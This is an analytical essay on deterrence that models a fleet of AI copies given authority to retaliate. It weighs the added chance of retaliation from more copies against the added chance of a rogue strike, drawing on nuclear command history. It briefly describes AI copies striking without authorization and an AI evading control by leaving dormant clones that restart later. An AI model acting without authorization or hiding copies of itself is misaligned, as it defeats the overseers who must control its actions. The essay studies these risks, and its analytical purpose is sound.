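# How the number of AI copies trades reliable retaliation against the chance of a rogue act

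## The demand for certain retaliation and no unauthorized attack

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that a ruinous reply would follow. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the Cold War. The threat works only if the retaliatory force can survive the attack, so states have used submarines, hardened silos and orders written in advance to help ensure they could still respond. An artificial intelligence (AI) system could in principle also serve as a retaliatory force. Because software is easy to copy, the system's owner could keep many copies in different places so that a single attack would be unlikely to destroy them all. Each added copy raises the chance that at least one survives to strike back, but also the chance that at least one strikes without being ordered to.

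A *first strike* is an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, and a *second strike* is the response to it. Both terms come from nuclear policy, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on guarantees that the United States could give its rivals, also applies "first strike" to other weapons. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) describes a secure second-strike capability as a state's ability to survive an adversary's first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival has little to gain from attacking such a state, however well the attack goes.

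Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Destroying the leaders, or their links to the forces, is called *decapitation*. The classic remedy is *predelegation*, in which a leader authorizes commanders in advance to use the weapons if the leader cannot be reached. In their 2017 chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers trace the practice to May 1957, when President Eisenhower authorized the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. From Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. The US government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, and whether any remains is not public.

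Predelegation costs almost nothing compared with a communications network hardened against every conceivable attack, and it keeps retaliation legal because the advance instructions stand in for the missing order. But someone has to write those instructions without knowing what the war will look like. One American plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of the two countries.

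### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the *always/never dilemma*. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to launch on a proper order, even after a surprise attack, and never to launch without one. Many measures that serve one demand harm the other. Arceneaux gives two examples. Leaders who delegate launch authority in advance can retaliate faster, but they also remove layers of authorization that might have stopped an unwanted launch. Leaders who oversee every step closely guard against unwanted launches, but they retaliate more slowly and leave the arsenal more exposed to decapitation.

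Predelegation shows why the conflict is hard to escape. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019) distinguishes the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. In most nuclear-armed states, the authority sits much higher in the chain of command than the ability. But a commander who has to act after every link to the capital has gone must already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. If the warheads had a coded lock and only the president could supply the code, that commander could not launch. Feaver and Geers reason that such a commander must therefore be able to make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Very little besides the commander's integrity then prevents a rogue launch.

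One way states have tried to get round this is by choosing when to give lower commanders the ability to launch. Arceneaux calls control "delegative" if they do so in peacetime, "conditional" if early in a crisis and "assertive" if late in one. Late delegation protects best against accidents and unauthorized use, but it risks leaving the state unable to retaliate after a first strike. Arceneaux places China among the states that delegate late in a crisis, and Russia and North Korea among those that delegate early in one.

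Another safeguard is to require two people to act together, which nearly all nuclear-armed states say they do at some point in the launch process. One disloyal officer then can't launch alone. The rule should also make retaliation less certain, since the loss of either officer could block a proper order. Yet Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states with collective decision-making as less credible than states where one leader decides. That finding concerns how rivals perceive a government in peacetime, so it is little evidence of whether a launch crew could still do its job after an attack.

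Automation mainly serves the "always" requirement, that retaliation be certain. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, presents the argument that fast and stealthy weapons leave less time to respond, so a state may want machinery that guarantees retaliation even if an attack cripples its command network. The nearest real precedent is a Soviet system that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter, or Dead Hand. They say it watched for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership. Lewis and Tertrais treat Dead Hand as a separate concept that the Soviet Union never implemented, and add that Perimeter has to be switched on. In both accounts, a person makes the final decision.

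### What copies of an AI system change

A state could go further and give the decision to an AI system. A *copy* is one running instance of the system that can act without the others, and the *fleet* is all the copies ready to retaliate. Three features distinguish a fleet from a handful of generals with sealed orders.

Extra copies of an AI system are cheap. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, while the cost of each additional task it performs is approaching zero. The United States predelegated authority to at most seven commanders, each with decades of service. Additional copies of an AI system need no years of service or separate vetting, but they do need computers, electricity and a connection to whatever they would strike with, all of which an enemy can attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt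 and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, judge that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. A hundred copies in one datacentre may therefore be little more likely to survive an attack than a single copy.

Eisenhower wanted the commanders briefed until they were all "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of their instructions, but that was an aspiration. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force, told a presidential commission that if Soviet planes were seen massing for an attack, his bombers would hit them before they took off. Copies of the same AI model come much closer to being of one mind from the start because they also share the same *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds to an input. This is an advantage if the copies read their instructions correctly. If they don't,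 they all share the same misreading, and a false signal that fools one copy may fool them all.

Finally, a copy that has lost contact with its owners must decide alone, like the cut-off commander. If it can retaliate without anyone's help, it can also attack that way. Such an attack is a *rogue act* if nobody with authority ordered it and the copy's instructions did not call for it. Malfunction, mistake, disobedience and outside manipulation can all lead to one.

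### What current writing says about AI and second strikes

Most of the recent literature on AI and deterrence is not about retaliation by AI systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. The means range from spying and tampering with training runs to missile attacks on datacentres. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, but the threatened attack would come before the rival has a decisive weapon, and no AI system would have to survive an attack and retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether such a regime could do more than slow AI development, and warns that if projects became hard to sabotage, it would depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

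Tan's model bears more directly on retaliation. Two players race to deploy a general AI system worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The system turns out safe with probability π, and otherwise both players suffer a loss of *D* from a catastrophe. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for the player who deploys first and the player who waits, so it cancels when a player compares the two options. The value at which racing becomes worthwhile therefore does not depend on *D*, and even a very large *D* deters neither player.

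Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π stands for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply. A player who waits suffers nothing, so the loss no longer cancels. Attacking pays only if the prize exceeds

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is small enough to ignore, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize as large as the loss from the catastrophe. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize must be nine times that loss. For a fleet of AI copies, π would be the chance that an attack disables every copy, and adding copies lowers it.

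Tan holds that there is no credible second strike in the AI race, because the winner will dominate the loser in every domain. Tan assumes this rather than deriving it from the model, and the evidence for it is thin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. If Tan's assumption is right, each copy's chance of surviving is close to zero, and no practical number of copies will make retaliation reliable. The number of copies matters in less lopsided contests.

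In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry that AI could produce breakthroughs that stop the United States from retaliating against an attack, and that submarines and warheads take too long to modify for the country to keep up. They propose preparing many different means of response that do not share the same weaknesses, though they concede that this could set off an arms race. Identical AI copies would not provide the variety they call for, however many there were.

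*Demonstrating Restraint* comes closest to describing an automated retaliator. It discusses "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an adversary's aggression and so could not be used for a first strike. The paper also notes that an operator might trick the shield into registering an attack that had not happened. Schwartz and Horowitz have evidence that automation makes threats more believable. They gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found automated threats more credible and were more willing to back down when faced with them. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do, but these suggest why a state might be tempted to automate.

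### Whether such a fleet exists

No public source describes a fleet of AI copies ready to retaliate. The case is hypothetical, though a military could be keeping such a fleet secret.

Government statements point the other way, at least for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, lists statements from seven nuclear-armed states in support of human control over nuclear use. It also notes that these states have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see less urgency in Washington, where nuclear uses of AI have lower priority than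 planning and intelligence analysis. Neither account describes an AI system with the authority to launch.

Cyber operations have moved further. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents about an early-stage US Army programme to build AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that find and "neutralize" targets in adversaries' computer systems. These agents would be used for attack, with no special role in retaliating against a first strike. On defence, an Army adviser quoted by DefenseScoop described agents that respond to intruders together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously". According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the head of Army Cyber Command said that humans still answer for all risk and that no agent yet takes on risk by itself. Feaver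 and Geers expected cyber conflict to create the same pressure to predelegate as nuclear war did, because attacks come fast and without warning. They thought the always/never dilemma would be milder in cyber conflict because a mistake would do less harm.

### The symbols and one rule of probability

Let *n* be the number of copies in the fleet. The *survival chance*, *s*, is the chance that a given copy survives an attack and retaliates. The *loss chance* is *q* = 1 − *s*, so a copy that survives but doesn't retaliate counts as lost. The *rogue chance*, *r*, is the chance that a given copy commits a rogue act within a year. *s* matters only if an attack comes, whereas *r* applies every year, in peace or war.

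Both halves of the problem ask for the chance that *at least one* copy does something, and dice show how to find it. Throw four dice. What is the chance of at least one six? Adding 1/6 four times gives 2/3, which is wrong, because it counts a throw with two sixes twice. (With seven dice the same method gives more than 1.) It is easier to work out the chance of no sixes and subtract. Each die misses with probability 5/6, so all four miss with probability (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48. The chance of at least one six is the remainder, about 0.52. In general, if each of *n* copies does something with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does it is

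1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Multiplying the chances of a miss works only if the dice are *independent*, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others. If the four dice were glued together so that they always showed the same face, the chance of at least one six would fall back to 1/6, and it would be the same with a hundred dice. Copies with the same weights may be partly correlated in this way, so the formula, which assumes independence, is a starting point.

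In the running example, a single copy has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and retaliating (*s* = 0.5) and a 1% chance of going rogue each year (*r* = 0.01). With two copies, the chance that at least one retaliates rises to 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, and the chance of at least one rogue act in a year rises to 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. The best number of copies depends heavily on *s* and *r*, but these values are only illustrative. Nobody has measured either one, and as far as anyone outside government can tell, nobody has built such a fleet. The example also assumes that *s* and *r* stay the same as the fleet grows, which the political scientist Scott Sagan's work on the hidden dangers of backup systems gives some reason to doubt.

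## How extra copies raise the chance that one survives to retaliate

Retaliation fails only if every copy is lost, which has a chance of *q*ⁿ if the copies fail independently. As with the dice, the chance that at least one copy retaliates is the remainder:

1 − *q*ⁿ.

For the running example (*s* = 0.5), it works out as follows.

| Copies | Chance that at least one retaliates | Gain from the last copy added |
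|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Each copy adds less than the one before because it makes a difference only if it survives an attack that disables all the others. If the fleet already has *n* copies, the chance of that is *q*ⁿ*s*, where *s* is the chance that a copy survives and *q* is the chance that it is disabled. When both are one half, the second copy makes the difference in one attack out of four, and the tenth in about one out of a thousand.

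A planner may instead start from a target, *T*, and ask how many copies will reach it. The chance of losing every copy, *q*ⁿ, must then be no more than 1 − *T*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *T*) / ln *q*,

rounded up to a whole copy. For a 99% chance of retaliation at *s* = 0.5, this is −4.605 / −0.693, or 6.6, so the planner needs 7 copies. At *s* = 0.1 it is −4.605 / −0.105, or 43.7, which means 44 copies. Raising the target to 99.9% takes about half as many again: 10 copies in the first case and 66 in the second.

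This assumes that one surviving copy can do enough damage to deter. If it took two, three copies at *s* = 0.5 would be able to do that much damage only 50% of the time, instead of 87.5%.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The idea of using extra copies to gain reliability comes from early computing, when a machine could contain thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which might fail. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann proposed feeding the same input to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave. He also analysed replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. If each component erred once in 200 operations, the chance of malfunction was roughly 3% with bundles of 1,000 wires, a few in a million with 5,000, and a few in ten billion with 10,000.

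If components erred in more than about 1.07% of operations, however, the risk of malfunction stayed above a fixed floor no matter how large the bundles were. Even with more reliable components, a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 times as many parts to run for eight hours between errors, which von Neumann thought impractical with the technology of the day.

A fleet in which any one copy can retaliate has no such threshold. As long as *s* is above zero, adding enough copies brings the chance of retaliation as close to certainty as the owner likes. But von Neumann's majority vote also overrules a machine that signals when it shouldn't, and a fleet in which each copy can strike alone lacks that protection.

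The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to organizations in 1969. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* quotes him as writing that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. Strictly, the chance of failure is what changes geometrically, so at *s* = 0.5, each added copy halves it. Landau was arguing against the belief that a good bureaucracy has no duplication. If every office has a job that nobody else can do, every office has to be close to perfect.

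Engineers also use this arithmetic to claim levels of reliability that they could never demonstrate in a laboratory, as Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two independent parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing. Downer doubts that real parts are independent enough to justify such figures.

The owner of a retaliatory fleet would have even less basis for estimating *s*, because nobody can rehearse a real first strike to measure it. Suppose the owner believes that *s* is 0.5 when it is actually 0.3. Ten copies then give a 97.2% chance of retaliation, not 99.9%, so the chance of no retaliation is nearly thirty times what the owner thinks it is.

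### What has to go right for one copy

*s* depends on more than surviving the blast. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) warned that retaliation was far from automatic and listed six hurdles a force had to clear, including surviving a surprise attack, keeping command and communications working, and getting past the enemy's defences.

For an AI copy, the hurdles reduce to four. The copy must escape destruction, learn that an attack has happened, still have the means to strike, and then actually strike. Call the chances *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each worked out on the assumption that the copy has cleared the earlier hurdles. Then

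*s* = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*.

Four fairly high chances can multiply to a mediocre one. If each is 84%, *s* is 0.84⁴, or about 0.5, as in the running example. A longer chain can succeed less often even when each step is more reliable. Acquisition Talk gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each 99% effective, which succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

If any one of the four chances is low, *s* is low for every copy. Suppose the attacker can cut most of the connections between the copies and their weapons, so that *c* drops from 84% to 17% while the other three chances stay the same. *s* falls to about 0.1, and the number of copies needed for a 99% chance of retaliation rises from 7 to 44. Repairing the connections would do as much as adding 37 copies. Better bunkers would barely help, because even making every copy indestructible would raise *s* only from 0.10 to 0.12.

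The calculation still treats each copy's connection as separate. If all the copies depend on one cable, cutting it disables them all, however many there are.

### What counts as a surviving copy

A model's weights could survive on a disk in a vault, but the model couldn't retaliate without infrastructure to run on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher 2026), a framework for regaining control of AI systems, lists five kinds of infrastructure on which advanced AI depends: datacentres, networks, power, production facilities and autonomous robots. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI system would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region. The list is meant for people trying to stop an AI system that has escaped control, but an attacker could use it equally well to choose targets for a first strike.

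A retaliating copy needs less, since it only has to keep working until it has struck. A computer with the weights loaded, a generator, a live connection and any codes or passwords required for the strike may be enough. The copy needs factories and robots only if it has to run for so long that its equipment needs replacing.

Backups are harder to count. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system could leave dormant clones of itself on scattered devices and start up again once people relax their guard. An owner could deliberately do something similar, with stored copies that start automatically when a regular signal from headquarters stops. Such a copy belongs in *n*, but its *s* has to include the chance that it starts and finds working hardware, power and access when it does. If three copies are running and a hundred more are on disks that nobody would be left to load, only the three running copies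 count toward *n*.

### Four submarines to keep one at sea

Navies also distinguish between the units they own and those ready to fight. Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol since 1969, and it uses a fleet of four to do so. The Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) considered whether three would be enough. It first estimated how many submarines, ships or aircraft each option would need in action during a crisis, then worked out how many Britain would have to buy, allowing for maintenance, training and crews.

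One submarine on patrol was enough because its *s* is high. Its long-range missiles let it hide far from the enemy, and the Cabinet Office judged that only a very sophisticated adversary could find and attack it, even after it had fired. Keeping one on patrol at all times is harder. Classified modelling suggested that over 20 years a fleet of three would risk multiple unplanned gaps between patrols, as well as regular planned ones. Britain's fleets of four had never had a gap. The published review doesn't give the expected number or length of the gaps, so outsiders can't turn the finding into a probability.

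The review also considered missiles in underground silos, which an enemy could easily locate. It set a minimum of two sites, so that an attacker would have to feel confident of destroying both before Britain could fire back. That minimum is based on a judgement about the attacker's willingness to take the risk, and no published calculation supports it.

The formula 1 − *q*ⁿ would greatly understate the chance that at least one submarine is on patrol. If four submarines were each at sea for a random quarter of the time, all four would be in port at once 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The navy avoids this by sending one out before another comes home. An owner of AI copies could do the same by never taking them all offline for updates at once.

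Danny Alexander, a minister in Britain's coalition government, favoured building three submarines instead of four and giving up continuous patrols outside a crisis. According to BASIC's *Commentary on the UK Trident Alternatives Review*, he put the saving at some £4 billion. The UK Government's *Written statement to Parliament* (2013), issued on the day of the review, kept the policy of continuous deterrence. *A Disturbance in the Force*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that Britain might not need a submarine always at sea to have a credible deterrent, though changing course would carry risks. The dispute was largely about whether patrols had to be continuous. A government needs four submarines to avoid any gap, but three may be enough if it trusts that it will have warning of an attack.

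### When another unit is worth its cost

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, offer a way to weigh such a purchase. Suppose that a military task is worth *V* if at least one unit accomplishes it, that each unit costs *C*, and that each succeeds independently with probability *p*. One unit gives an expected payoff of *pV* − *C*. Two units succeed with probability (2 − *p*)*p*, so they give (2 − *p*)*pV* − 2*C*. The second unit pays for itself if

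(1 − *p*)*pV* > *C*.

The left side is the chance that the first unit fails and the second succeeds, multiplied by the value of success. It is largest when *p* is 0.5, where a second unit adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The second unit adds only 9 points when *p* is 0.9, because the first unit usually succeeds anyway. It also adds only 9 points when *p* is 0.1, because it usually fails too.

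The same reasoning applies to larger fleets. With *n* copies in place, another is worth having as long as *q*ⁿ*sV* exceeds *C*. If a copy costs 1% of *V* and *s* is 0.5, the owner should stop at six, because a seventh would raise the chance of retaliation by only 0.8 percentage points. For Britain, a fourth submarine that cost £4 billion and raised that chance by, say, five points would be worth buying if the government valued the ability to retaliate at more than £80 billion. *V* is hard to estimate because a deterrent does most of its good by preventing an attack.

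Blanken and Lepore use "true redundancy" for identical units of which only one has to succeed, such as parallel links in a military communications network. Identical AI copies would fit this definition. They use "mission overlap" for different kinds of unit that can each do the whole job, such as American bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. Developing several kinds of weapon costs more, but an enemy tactic that defeats one kind may not work on the others.

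In the ideal case, the second unit works every time the first one fails. Success is then certain, and the second unit is worth buying if (1 − *p*)*V* > *C*. At *p* = 0.5 this makes it twice as valuable as an independent unit. (The ideal is possible only if *p* is at least 0.5, since two units that each succeed less than half the time can't cover every case between them.)

Blanken and Lepore blame some military duplication on services that want bigger budgets, and on the politicians and contractors who profit from the spending. In the 1950s, the US Air Force developed a medium-range missile called Thor while the Army developed its own, Jupiter, though one general said the two were much alike.

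Price limits the number of submarines, but AI copies may be so cheap that it hardly matters. If each copy cost a millionth of *V*, the rule would justify 19 of them at *s* = 0.5. *C* covers only the cost of fielding a unit, though, so the rule values a copy that might attack without orders the same as one that never would.

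## How extra copies raise the chance that one acts without authorization

The rule that gave the chance of at least one six also gives the chance of at least one rogue act in a year. If the copies go rogue independently, it is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

In the running example, where *r* is 0.01, it works out as follows.

| Copies | Chance of at least one rogue act in a year | *n* × *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
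| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |

The last column approximates the chance of at least one rogue act in a year by multiplying *n* by *r*. This product is the average number of rogue acts per year, so it overstates the chance, just as adding up the dice did. The error is small while *nr* is below about 0.1, and in that range doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the risk.

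The tenth copy adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk, almost as much as the first. By contrast, at *s* = 0.5, the first copy adds 50 points to the chance of retaliation and the tenth adds only 0.1. The risk keeps rising because in nearly every year none of the other copies goes rogue, so a rogue act by the new copy would be the only one.

### Risk that builds up with time

Retaliation matters only on the day of an attack, but a rogue act can happen on any day. Suppose each copy commits rogue acts at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) per year. Divide *T* years into many short intervals, in each of which a copy has a tiny chance of going rogue. Multiplying the chances of getting through every interval, for every copy, gives exp(−λ*nT*), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one rogue act is therefore

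1 − exp(−λ*nT*).

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, use the same formula without the *n*. They show that an event with a rate of 0.01 per year has a 1% chance of happening within a year, 9.5% within a decade and 63% within a century. At rates this low, λ and *r* are almost equal.

If ten copies are each ten times as dependable as those in the running example, λ is 0.001. Over ten years, λ*nT* is 0.1 and the chance of at least one rogue act is 9.5%. For a given λ, this chance depends only on the product of *n* and *T*, so 100 copies would run the same risk in a single year. Over 57 years, as long as Britain's submarine patrols have run, the ten copies would have a 43% chance of at least one rogue act.

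The rate λ is unlikely to stay constant. Baum and colleagues expect false alarms to be more frequent and more believable when tensions are high. If a crisis multiplied λ by 100, one month of it would add as much risk as eight calm years. Repairs would lower the rate. If the owner fixed enough faults to halve it every year, ten copies that started at λ = 0.001 would have only about a 2% chance of ever committing a rogue act. But each new version of the model could bring new faults and push the rate back up.

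A clean record is weak evidence that the rate of unauthorized acts is low. Ten copies that run for ten years without incident have a record of 100 *copy-years*. Even if the true rate were 0.03 per copy-year, thirty times the figure above, about one such fleet in twenty would have no incidents. A clean record can also include near misses. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. According to the National Security Archive (2022), one of them went through its normal arming sequence except for a single switch, which was set to "safe". The archive also quotes a top safety official at an American weapons laboratory, who wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

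### Dividing one allowance among many weapons

An owner can also work out how dependable each copy must be from a limit for the whole fleet. If the owner will accept an average of *A* rogue acts a year from *n* copies, each copy's share is *A*/*n*. With *A* = 0.01, the yearly limit per copy is 1 in 1,000 for ten copies and 1 in 10,000 for a hundred.

The US military did this calculation for nuclear weapons in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a secret report by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project that has since been declassified. A "premature" was a nuclear explosion before the intended time. The project's analysts complained that existing safety requirements were inconsistent and covered only component failure. They thought human error was about ten times as likely to cause an explosion, though they admitted this was an educated guess.

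They found only one study that offered a logical basis for a limit. In 1955, an Army office listed the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and matched each to the size of nuclear explosion that would have done similar harm. The Army reasoned that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate.

The 1957 analysts turned the Army's rates into a limit for each weapon:

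allowed probability per weapon = acceptable accidents per year × years in the stockpile ÷ number of weapons.

For weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, the acceptable rate was 0.008 accidents a year, or one every 125 years. The government removed the stockpile numbers before releasing the report, but suppose there were 1,000 such weapons and each stayed in the stockpile for ten years. Each could then have at most a 1 in 12,500 chance of exploding by accident during that time. If there were 10,000 weapons, the limit would be 1 in 125,000.

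The analysts also calculated how sure people could be that no accident would happen under these limits. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman reconstructed their figures in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*.

| Explosive yield | Acceptable accidents per year | Chance of no accident in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | over 99.9% |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | over 99.9% |
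| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 99.7% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 98.0% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 92.3% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 60.7% |

The last column is exp(−*AT*), with *T* = 10. It doesn't depend on the number of weapons because each weapon's limit was a share of *A*, so Hellman could check the figures without knowing the size of the stockpile.

At the Army's rate for the smallest weapons, the chance of a decade without an accidental nuclear explosion was only about 61%. The analysts thought this too low and proposed a stricter limit for weapons under a kiloton. The Army's rates for all six classes add up to about 0.06 accidents a year, which gives a 55% chance of a decade without any.

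Hellman does not endorse the comparison with natural disasters and considers ten years far too short a period. A failure rate of 1% a year can look tolerable over ten years, but Hellman points out in a later chapter that if nuclear deterrence failed at that rate, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war in their lifetime.

The 1957 analysts themselves had doubts about basing the limit on natural disasters. They wrote that people tend to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame the military and its scientists for a nuclear accident. They also worried that the country might mistake an accident for an enemy attack and retaliate. That worry is even greater for a retaliatory fleet of AI copies, because its rogue act would be a strike on a rival, who might well strike back. A limit based on floods and tornadoes would therefore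 allow far too much risk.

### A larger allowance for weapons held ready

The 1955 study had two sets of rates. The wartime rates matched the record of natural disasters, and the peacetime rates, shown in the table above, were about a tenth as high. The 1957 analysts suggested using the wartime rates for weapons kept ready for use, even in peacetime. They argued that if the country wanted to be able to retaliate, "it must accept some degree of risk".

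The analysts also had a practical reason. The estimated risk for a weapon outside ordinary storage was usually much larger than the peacetime limit. Meeting that limit would have required more safety features, which would have made the weapon less likely to work when the military wanted it to, and the analysts doubted that the armed services would accept any further loss of reliability. In the terms used for a fleet of copies, the analysts allowed a higher *r* to protect *s*.

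The analysts accepted ten times as many accidents among weapons held ready, and assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be held ready. Each ready weapon therefore had a limit 100 times as high as an ordinary weapon's. The analysts found that this gave too little assurance for weapons under 10 kilotons, so they tightened the limit for those.

These two sets of rates may also explain something that puzzled Hellman. He estimated that natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year. If a rate of 0.00001 a year for the largest bombs was meant to match that toll, one explosion would have to kill 50 million people, roughly a third of the population at the time. But the analysts said that the disaster record corresponded to the wartime rate, which was ten times as high. At that rate, one explosion would have to kill 5 million people, which is much more plausible for a bomb of more than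 ten megatons.

The analysts warned that the military might put many more weapons on alert and so invalidate their figures, and within four years it was doing so. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), written by engineers at Sandia Corporation, which ran one of the weapons laboratories, describes bombs on airborne and ground alert, missiles on alert, and air-defence weapons deployed with American and allied forces. More weapons on alert meant more opportunities for something to go wrong. The engineers divided the danger into spontaneous equipment failure, equipment failure caused by fire or shock, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorized use. They included in deliberate use a crew that might be entirely loyal but fired because of "faulty local intelligence" or because it misjudged a nuclear accident nearby.

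A fleet could face equivalents of all four, so *r* has to include them all. When the separate chances are small, they add up, so halving the rate of software faults does little if most rogue acts would come from misjudgement. Deliberate acts are the hardest to quantify. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), analysts at first relied on expert judgement and later studied how hard it would be to defeat the safeguards.

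The strategist Fred Iklé recalled that until 1957 American nuclear weapons had no safety locks and that one person acting alone could have set one off (Isegoria, *Nuclear Explosion*). In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a study for the think tank RAND, Iklé (1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and sensors to block any firing that did not follow an authorized launch.

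A good lock can offset the risk added by having more weapons. If it stops 99 out of 100 rogue attempts, a hundred locked weapons are about as safe as one unlocked weapon. Locks can also interfere with retaliation. Sandia Corporation's engineers favoured remotely operated coded switches inside the weapons, but warned that an enemy might find a way to use such controls to disable a significant part of the arsenal.

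Modern American limits cap the probability that an individual weapon fails, on the assumption that weapons fail independently, according to Darby's *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (2011), a report from Sandia National Laboratories. If the cap stays the same while the stockpile grows, the total risk grows with it. The 1957 formula avoided this by dividing a fixed total risk by the number of weapons.

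An AI copy kept ready to retaliate adds to the risk of a rogue strike, much as a weapon on alert does, because both retaliation and a rogue strike require a live connection and codes. A stored copy with neither adds little to the risk.

### A stockpile that sets itself off

During the Cold War, a mistake by either side could have drawn in the other. Bereanu (1983), in *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System*, modelled both sides' arsenals as a single system. He concluded that an arms race gradually turns two opposing arsenals into one stockpile that nobody controls and that can activate itself at random. The main source of randomness in his model is the software of early-warning systems, which he thought could never be free of errors. Missiles that are faster or based closer to their targets could drastically increase the danger.

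Bereanu also gave conditions under which self-activation has a probability of 1, and took this as proof that humanity cannot simply live with nuclear weapons. Long-run certainty is a weaker result than it sounds, because any constant rate above zero leads to it. The probability 1 − exp(−λ*nT*) approaches 1 as *T* grows. Ten copies, each with a rate of λ = 0.001 a year, would take a hundred years on average to produce their first rogue act, and a rate that fell fast enough might never produce one. No self-activation has happened in the 43 years since Bereanu wrote, but that record is good evidence only against rates above about 7% a year.

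His idea of treating two arsenals as one also applies to AI fleets. If two rivals each keep ten copies, and a rogue strike by either side would trigger the other's retaliation, both face the risk from all twenty, though each controls only ten.

### When the most mistaken copy decides

Many rogue acts could begin with a false alarm. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) studied data from the North American air defence command, assuming that a country would launch as soon as it had warning of an attack. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to trigger a strike.

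Baum and colleagues describe a model of the American system in which a false alarm leads to a launch only if two successive conferences each pass it upwards and a third, which briefs the president, ends in a decision to launch. If each step stopped nine in ten of the false alarms that reached it, one in a thousand would lead to a launch. A copy that has lost contact with its owners has nobody above it to stop a mistake, so with a single check of the same quality it would act on one false alarm in ten.

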